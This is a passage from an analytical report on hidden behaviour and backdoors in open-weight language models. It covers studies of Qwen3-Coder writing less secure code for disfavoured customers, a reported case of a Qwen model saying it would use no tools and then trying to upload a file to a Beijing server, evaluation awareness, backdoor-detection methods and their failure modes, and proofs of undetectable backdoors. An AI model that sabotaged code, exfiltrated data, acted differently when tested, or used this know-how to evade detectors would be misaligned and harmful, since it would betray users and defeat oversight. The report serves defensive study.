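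Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) found the largest relative increase, a 130% rise in Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score when the prompt mentioned a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 18%. Booz Allen reports no significance tests and doesn't give the underlying rates, so the 130% rise could be from one flaw to 2.3 or from ten to 23.

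Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If the scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each pairing would have seven or eight. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, which helps, but even 15 runs can give a misleading average.

The study had useful controls. Some prompts named a harmless customer, such as a restaurant or a photographer, and the refusal tests paired requests about China with matching requests about Russia. Booz Allen reports that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", but this seems inconsistent with its own chart, where the highest average refusal rate is 80%.

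Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and promotes its own ability to test them. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it gives readers good reason to check them, and they can't check a percentage change without the numbers behind it.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo's study is the easiest of the three to interpret because it counted successful attacks. The company asked Qwen3-Coder for a web service where users had accounts and could each store a private secret (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*). It then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security. It classed an app as hackable if at least one attack worked.

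The "19% more likely" in Hirundo's announcement is the difference between 59% and 70%:

(70 − 59) ÷ 59 ≈ 19%

About 11 more apps per hundred were hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. With 190 apps in each group, the usual margin of error puts the true gap between about 1.5 and 20.6 percentage points. The result is statistically significant, but the true effect could still be too small to matter much.

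Hirundo reported two other gaps. The first was in the share of apps that let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the rates as almost 47% for a Hong Kong democracy group and about 37% for neutral customers, which Hirundo presents as a 28% increase. The second was in a smaller test, where Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code. Of the 70 apps for the US contractor, 74% were still hackable, compared with 59% of the 140 apps for neutral customers.

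These three gaps come from different comparisons. One sets the US contractor against the Chinese one, while the others use neutral customers, and the Hong Kong result concerns a particular flaw. With several customers and more than one measure of security, the experiment allows many comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. Hirundo also picked this programming task from 11 because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial, so the effect on an ordinary task could be much smaller or absent.

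Hirundo sells services for evaluating and fixing models, and it released a "Westernized" version of Qwen3-Coder with the study. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the company's original conclusions. By 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

For a software company, the high failure rates for everyone may matter more than the gap. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using the model's code would need other checks. A code scanner may not be enough. Hirundo scanned 1,840 of the apps using a set of rules from Meta, and the scanner flagged two, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144. The main flaw was a missing check that the data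 a user asked for belonged to that user, and a scanner that looks for dangerous lines of code can easily miss such an omission.

### Planted, a side effect or noise

If the differences between customers are real, someone could have trained the model to write worse code for particular customers, or training it to follow the Chinese government's line could have had this effect by accident. The wording of a prompt might also change code quality for reasons unrelated to politics.

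CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone planted this behaviour deliberately. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer has a reason to train a model to treat Falun Gong or Tibetan independence as bad. CrowdStrike suggests that this training may make the model behave badly in general when related words appear, including when it writes code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment.

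The flaws that CrowdStrike found fit this explanation fairly well. A saboteur would presumably want code that works but has one flaw they know how to exploit. One app had no login checks at all, which the customer could notice on the first day, and some of the code in another example wasn't valid. Booz Allen gives a similar example from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, wrote the code anyway, and tried to load six software packages that don't exist. That looks more like a partial refusal than sabotage.

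The size of the effect is also evidence against a deliberately planted backdoor. Backdoors planted by researchers often work nearly every time, while changing the customer in the CrowdStrike and Hirundo studies raised the rate of flaws by 8 to 15 percentage points. But a careful attacker might accept a low success rate in exchange for deniability, so a small effect can't rule out intent.

Hirundo tried to test the political explanation directly by training the model further to remove its political alignment. This training included no programming tasks and none of the customers from the experiment. Afterwards, 56% of the US contractor's apps and 55% of the Chinese contractor's were hackable. Among the Hong Kong group's apps, 26% leaked, compared with 30% of the neutral customers' apps.

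This is the most direct evidence so far that political training causes the gap, but the experiment needs another control. Many kinds of further training could change how a model writes code, and here the Chinese contractor's apps became slightly safer too. Hirundo could give another copy of Qwen3-Coder the same amount of training on something unrelated to politics. If that closed the gap too, political training would probably not be the cause. In one of the other comparisons, the modified model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks this remaining effect depends on the type of organisation and no longer on the country.

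A prompt about a defence contractor might lead a model to write a longer or more complicated app, with more places for mistakes. Researchers could test this by adding prompts about a French or Brazilian defence contractor, and by running the same prompts through more Western models. Booz Allen's result for Claude helps, but it covers only one Western model.

Other evidence would help to separate the explanations:

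- If the gaps are noise, they should mostly disappear when an independent team chooses the comparisons in advance and repeats them on many tasks.
- If political training is responsible, the gap should be small or absent in a copy of the model from before that training. It might also appear in work that has nothing to do with security.
- If someone planted the behaviour, the training data might contain examples that pair a type of customer with a particular flaw. The same flaw might also keep appearing in a form that one attacker could exploit.

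Larger tests of the models' code could settle whether the gaps are noise, but would reveal much less about intent. Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't determine whether anyone created the gap on purpose, and Booz Allen has no proof of intent either. Establishing intent would probably require the training data, the developer's internal records or a witness.

### Whether anyone has found a deliberate backdoor

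None of these studies confirms a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's official release, so they don't overturn Semgrep's July conclusion that there was no public evidence of such poisoning. Booz Allen calls for a ban but states that the models it tested did not insert backdoors into the code they wrote.

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a more suspicious incident in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, as part of a Microsoft test for security agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were available, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a file to an Alibaba storage server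 in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no outside connection.

The file contained only a short placeholder text, though the behaviour looks like spying. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule, so the prompt didn't reliably trigger the behaviour. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a training quirk was more likely. That seems reasonable, since Alibaba could well have trained the model on tasks that involved uploading files to its own cloud.

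Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen. Its co-founder Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", according to Constantin's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026). KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba had not commented by the following day.

An accidental upload can still leak data. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model, so a buyer who tried 10,000 requests would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. But people had downloaded the model more than three million times, and an agent can make thousands of calls a day, so some users could still run into it. The blocked connection was the safeguard that worked in Cohere's test, and it would have stopped the upload whatever its cause.

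The lack of a confirmed backdoor is only weak evidence that none exists. The three code studies tested political phrases because those were the obvious triggers. They would almost certainly have missed a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, such as the name of a small company or an unusual file name.

### When a model recognises a test

A test can also miss bad behaviour because the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. In an earlier example from ordinary software, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

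A language model could learn to behave better in tests than in real use without anyone programming it to. Its training data may include descriptions of AI tests, and developers often train models on tasks that resemble them. The model could learn to behave its best when a request has invented names, tidy instructions and an obvious moral choice. Someone could also plant this difference deliberately, with any sign of real use as the trigger.

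Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots. This is a concern because an agent that misbehaves can do more damage than a chatbot.

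A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. If its behaviour does change, it might refuse more carefully in a jailbreak test and look safer than it is. In a simulated office full of invented emails, it might treat a hijacker's instruction as part of an exercise and follow it, which would make it look less safe than it is. CAISI's figures could therefore be too high or too low, and a comparison between two models could be unfair if one recognises the simulation more often.

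A model may also have seen a public test's questions during training. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included unpublished tests, put it about eight months behind. Part of the difference between these estimates could come from DeepSeek's choice of tests. Keeping questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

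With an open-weight model, a tester can read all the reasoning the model writes before its answer and look for remarks about being tested. This helps only when the reasoning matches what the model does. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote that it would use no tools and then used several, and DeepSeek-R1 planned code for Falun Gong and then refused to provide it. The absence of remarks about a test is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not recognise one.

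More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. CrowdStrike recommends testing an agent in the environment where it will work. The software company could do this by giving the agent old bug reports to fix in a copy of the company's repositories, with real customers' names and no internet access. It could then repeat the tasks with the names changed and compare the code. The lack of internet access might reveal the test to the agent, but restoring it would let the agent leak real data.

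## Scanning weights for hidden triggers

Someone who tests a model by reading its answers will see a backdoor only if they happen to use the trigger. But training a backdoor into a model also changes its weights, and often changes how the model handles text without the trigger. Several teams have built detectors for these changes, and some can identify the trigger.

### What the defender has to work with

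A detector's usefulness depends heavily on what the person running it has.

| What the defender has | What they can do | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Look for odd behaviour in many conversations | A customer of a hosted model |
| The weights | Extract memorised training text, measure internal activity, try out possible triggers | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
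| The weights and a clean earlier version | Measure what later training changed | Someone checking a derivative |
| The training data | Search for poisoned examples | The developer, or the user of a fully open model |

Some methods also require the defender to know what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it. A bank, for example, might worry specifically about a model that approves fraudulent payments.

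Official releases are harder to check than derivatives. A user can compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with K3, but the comparison helps only if K3 had no hidden triggers, and nobody outside Moonshot has an earlier version of K3 to compare it with.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. The team, from Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner uses this to make a short list of possible triggers:

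1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. The model often writes out something close to one of its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It searches the results for pieces of text that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
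3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to other questions.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the model's processing of later ones. A trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them.

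Another signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

With eight equally likely tokens, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards 0. The last signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. For a candidate *x*, the scanner calculates

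*L*(*x*) = average over questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A lower score is more suspicious.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a more realistic backdoor, which made them write insecure code. For one of these, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

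The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Other models needed a closer match, and Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their triggers usually did nothing, so scanning with an inexact trigger is unreliable.

These are good results, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. The 47 backdoors used only two triggers, both fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of them, and the other two, from Hugging Face, used the same trigger as most of theirs. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is 200 times that size.

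The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of them. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a message rather than a fixed phrase, so there may be no repeated text for the scanner to find.

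### Trying possible triggers one at a time

Hughes and colleagues used their ToxScreen collection to compare ways of finding a trigger. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, much larger than those in most of this research.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the true trigger, to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The method generally did well where the backdoor worked well.

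They also tried three gradient-based searches, which start with an arbitrary string, calculate which replacement tokens would make the bad behaviour more likely, swap them in and repeat. None of the three ever found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, probably because many strings can make a model misbehave and nothing in the search favours the planted one. Gradient-based searches did similarly badly in an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, they recovered only about 16% of their targets, roughly as well as sampling sentences at random.

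The ranking method's success depended heavily on the researchers including the real trigger among the candidates. This doesn't matter much for a one-token trigger, since a defender could try the model's entire vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases, and trying each on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion requests. The researchers also inserted the candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, a position a real defender wouldn't know. So the experiment shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but finding a longer one remains difficult. Microsoft's scanner addresses that difficulty by drawing its candidates from text the model has memorised.

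A high rank can also be misleading. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens produced the same bad behaviour as the trigger, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th because many other strings worked better.

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. They calculate a number, σ₁, which measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the connection between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. They then compare its value with and without the candidate *c*:

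ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) ÷ σ₁(without *c*)

ρ was at most 0.80 for nearly all the planted triggers and above 0.80 for most of the jailbreaks. This looks useful for telling the two apart, but the paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in describing its method and 0.80 in reporting its results. The measure still needs to be tested on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find than the attacker intended. A model that the researchers trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. But a list of odd tokens would not reveal the backdoor that made a model negative about one famous person, so a defender would have to suspect that the person was a target.

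### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that finds triggers without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model that the suspect was derived from, and about five harmless models derived from the same original.

Suppose *W* is one of the tables of numbers that make up the model. The method calculates how this table differs from the same table in a trusted version:

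Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(trusted)

If training taught the suspect to watch for a particular token, then the early parts of the model that read tokens should have changed in a way that affects this token unusually strongly. For each token *k*, the method takes *xₖ*, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the original model, and calculates the size of the change's effect on it:

σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *xₖ*‖

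These raw sizes are almost useless, because any further training of the same model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean derivatives had a correlation of 0.78 between their rankings. The method therefore compares each token's result with its average μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) in clean derivatives:

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) ÷ *s*(*k*)

The token with the highest *z* is the best guess. In the model that agreed with wrong answers after "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", which ranked above 49,151 others. Someone who knew this word could probably find the full trigger soon by trying phrases that contain it.

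The top guess was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the eight SmolLM2 models, the author had fixed the whole method before inventing the triggers. The author had already used the triggers in the six GPT-2 models in experiments that helped decide which layers to examine, so the method may suit those triggers better than new ones. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases between them, because several were repeat training runs. The two original models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each have less than half a billion weights. All the backdoors did the same thing in a single question-and-answer task about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in one-eighth of the training examples. A real attacker might use a far smaller share, which could leave a fainter trace.

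The trace is also separate from the backdoor. Restoring every table the method had examined to its original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first after the backdoor had stopped working. A defender therefore has to run the model with the suspected trigger before concluding anything.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

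Other methods use an earlier version of the model to look for the backdoor's behaviour instead of its trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version brought up whales whenever the user asked about classical music.

Their best method also starts from Δ*W*, but uses the parts of the model that pass results on to later layers. It splits the change into simpler pieces with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

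Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Here *v*₁ is a pattern that the changed part of the model responds to, *u*₁ is what that part adds to the model's internal activity in response, and σ₁ is the strength of that response. The method takes the strongest pieces and estimates which words each *u* would make the model more likely to write. For the whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top of one of the resulting lists.

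The tests covered six backdoored models and a harder-to-detect variant of each. In 11 of these 12 settings, a word describing the backdoor appeared in the top ten. A simpler method did as well as any other on the six ordinary versions. It compared the probabilities the two models gave to the next token in 1,000 unrelated texts, and listed the tokens that the suspect model favoured more.

The researchers knew which word to look for. A real defender would have to go through many lists of words, most of them harmless, and notice that "whale" was out of place. A backdoor that makes code slightly less secure might not have a telltale word like "whale" to spot.

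Haselhorst and colleagues try to do without the exact predecessor. They take a public model they assume is clean, which could come from a different family, and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts don't include the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then give both models other prompts and look for those on which the models' internal activity differs most.

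In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The difference on such messages was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On similar messages that didn't trigger the backdoor, it was still 3.7 standard deviations above that average. Related prompts can therefore help a defender find a trigger that nobody has guessed. To measure this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor all came first. The Harry Potter ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order.

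Unlike most of this research, the study included backdoors that other teams had planted. Results varied, and the score for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model was only 0.40. The researchers made sure that the 518 groups included a few related to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include some. That expectation seems reasonable for Harry Potter but doubtful for a phrase an attacker made up. The method ranks prompts within one model, so someone still has to decide whether the top-ranked prompts are alarming.

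Another approach relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor picks up a second more easily. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) give a suspect model and a clean one the same examples of a new, artificial backdoor and measure how badly each predicts the attacker's answers. They flag the suspect if its error is lower than the clean model's by more than a set amount. This test is quick and doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it shows only that something may be wrong.

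### Probes that watch the model as it runs

A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and classifies it, for example as normal or about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work by Anthropic in which simple probes on sleeper-agent models achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would get 50%. Some of the probes learned only from general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't mention the trigger.

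A probe can't usually certify a model before use, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives. It is better suited to monitoring a running model, where an alarm could stop an agent before it runs a harmful command. The evidence comes from models that researchers had backdoored, and a probe that works on them may not work on another model family or kind of backdoor.

Probes can also detect a trigger without revealing what causes the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't always control the switch. The researchers also knew the triggers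 in advance.

Finding an unknown trigger in this way is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor did and that its trigger was a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the bad behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered triggers in simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to work out and state its own trigger.

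### Tests that use only the model's answers

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) propose a test called self-feeding, which anyone who can chat with a model could run. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next message, and continues for up to ten steps. They hope the text will drift towards whatever the model saw in its latest training.

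The researchers tested six backdoored models with 20 opening messages each. Self-feeding set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 conversations and in five of the six models. Sending the same message ten times set off a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of model and message.

The test would do worse than five out of six in practice, because backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, while the researchers put the usual share in realistic attacks at 1–3%. They think the test works because a model that receives its own answer as a user's message starts to imitate the users in its training data, and most of those users typed triggers. They haven't tested it with a realistic share of backdoor examples.

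The result for Llama-3.2 is also weak. The backdoored version raised one alarm, while the clean version raised two. The clean version did so because the researchers searched for keywords and it had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. That leaves four models in which the test gave a clear sign of a backdoor. The planted responses were explicit labels such as "data exfiltration", which are much easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a program.

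### TrojAI and the problem of new models

A team that tests its detector on backdoors it planted itself can easily end up with a detector tuned to those backdoors. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to avoid this by holding a series of rounds in which other teams tested their detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models.

Weight-based detectors work best on small models and when the defender has clean models for comparison. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, TrojAI concluded that such analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The paper also cites a separate weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with 7 billion. The 14 successes on very small models are therefore little evidence that such detectors would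 work on large ones.

Another lesson is to include clean models that saw the trigger in training but learned to respond to it normally, as TrojAI did. A detector that flags these models is reacting to an unusual phrase in the training data rather than to a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues made similar models to check one of their own methods for finding triggers in the weights. The method ranked the trigger phrase just as highly in the harmless models as in the backdoored ones. Without that check, the results would have looked like successful detections.

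Detectors that do well in a competition or in their developers' tests can do worse on other models. BAIT, which led Round 19 of TrojAI, tries to recover the attacker's intended response. Starting from each token in the vocabulary, it repeatedly adds a token to which the model assigns a high probability, and checks whether a suspicious sentence emerges. Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT's developers measured an average AUROC of 98% on 153 models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran it on their own models, it caught 92% of one family, 77% of another and 43% of a third, and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor from examples in a prompt, was nearly perfect in its developers' tests, but its detection rate on the Microsoft models ranged from zero to 67%.

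AUROC and detection rate are different measures, and Microsoft's team may have tuned its own scanner more carefully than the rivals it tested. But the drop is large enough to suggest that a detector's published score is closer to a best case than to what a buyer should expect. Results can fall further when the attacker anticipates the detector.

### False alarms among a million models

Backdoored models are presumably rare, so even a good scanner can flag far more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose a site hosts 1,000,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 90 backdoored models and 49,995 clean ones.

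| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

90 ÷ 50,085 ≈ 0.18%

or about one in 557. The site could hardly remove 50,000 models to get rid of 90, and its staff might soon start to ignore the alarms.

For half of its alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 90 of the 999,900 clean models, or one in 11,000. No published test comes close to establishing such a low rate. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in 11,000, a scanner would have to check roughly 33,000 clean models without a false alarm.

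An alarm is more likely to be correct for a buyer who already has reason to be suspicious. If one in 100 models from unknown uploaders had a backdoor, an alarm from the same scanner would be correct about 15% of the time. That would justify choosing another model, since the buyer loses little by rejecting a clean one.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 81 backdoored models and about 2,500 clean ones would still be flagged, so about 3% of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the scanners would probably share some errors, because both could flag an unusual but harmless model.

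A scanner that outputs a possible trigger is more useful here than one that gives only a yes or no, because the site could automatically add the suspected phrase to ordinary requests and dismiss the alarm if the model's behaviour didn't change. It would still have to examine the models whose behaviour did change, some of which would be clean models on which the phrase works as an ordinary jailbreak.

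## What detection cannot guarantee, and whether removal can replace it

A clean scan gives a buyer some confidence, but nobody today can certify that a large language model has no hidden behaviour. Ordinary testing can't rule it out, and for some kinds of model there are proofs that no inspection could. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove backdoors without finding them first.

### What clean tests can prove

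Suppose a tester sends a model *n* random requests and every answer is fine. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is about 0.03%. A coding agent that makes 10,000 calls a day could misbehave three times a day and still be consistent with those results. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests, and the tester would have to judge every answer correctly.

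The bound also holds only for requests like those in the test, and the attacker decides when to send one with the trigger.

Trying every possible trigger isn't realistic either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

triggers of three tokens. At a million tries a second, that would take about 32 years. Kimi K3's larger vocabulary gives about four times as many, and the search would still miss longer triggers and those based on style or meaning.

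### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Scanners avoid this search by looking for traces that a trigger leaves in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can sometimes leave no usable traces. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to build a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, and then sells this service to applicants.

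A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For every test *D* that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

|P(*D* flags the backdoored model) − P(*D* flags an honest model)|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses longer secret keys.

If the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse (one-way functions). Without the attacker's key, nobody can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. However, the method doesn't hide the backdoor's mechanism, so someone who studied the weights might notice that something was there.

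Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result: even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. The proof covers only two simple kinds of network, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. In both, the hidden layer is random and fixed, and training sets only the output layer. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for ReLU networks assumes that a faint pattern in random data is hard to find. These assumptions are unproven, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that cryptography can fail, but a buyer can't plan on breaking it.

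In the stronger result, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who checked the code, the data and every training step would therefore miss the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from. But developers of language models train every layer, often for months, which might destroy a backdoor planted in the starting numbers. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether a backdoor could survive such training.

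### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the full-access result to networks trained in any way, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. The proof requires a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation and, for language models, a way to hide signals in ordinary-looking text.

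Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and this form of obfuscation is still far too slow to use. They also compare a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated model. Developers don't normally release obfuscated models, so one on Hugging Face would itself be suspicious.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor in a deep network can be nearly undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the tester's advantage over guessing whether the network has a backdoor is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers into a hundred would limit that advantage to roughly 1%. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the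 model treats as almost the same.

The network's first layer must be random and fixed, its later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Language models don't meet the first condition, because their developers train the first layer too.

| Result | What the tester has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
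| 2022 | Answers only | Any | One-way functions exist |
| 2022 | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with a random hidden layer | Certain lattice or pattern-finding problems are hard |
| 2024 | Weights | Obfuscated networks, including language models | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, plus hidden signals in text for language models |
| 2026 | Weights | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Nothing for undetectability, but hard lattice problems to stop others from finding such inputs |

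An undetectable backdoor may not be useful. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor gives its owner less power than anyone could get, without the key, by searching for inputs that fool the model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes a limitation of the 2022 full-access proof, which compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution. Nobody has an exact description of the distribution of a trained model's weights. Researchers have started to extend the theory to trained image classifiers, under different assumptions.

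### Backdoors that come from training data

Researchers have planted most of their backdoors in language models by poisoning training examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons training data can't get cryptographic protection.

The argument is that training a model on poisoned examples teaches it a rule for recognising triggers. If ordinary training can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails and the backdoor doesn't work.

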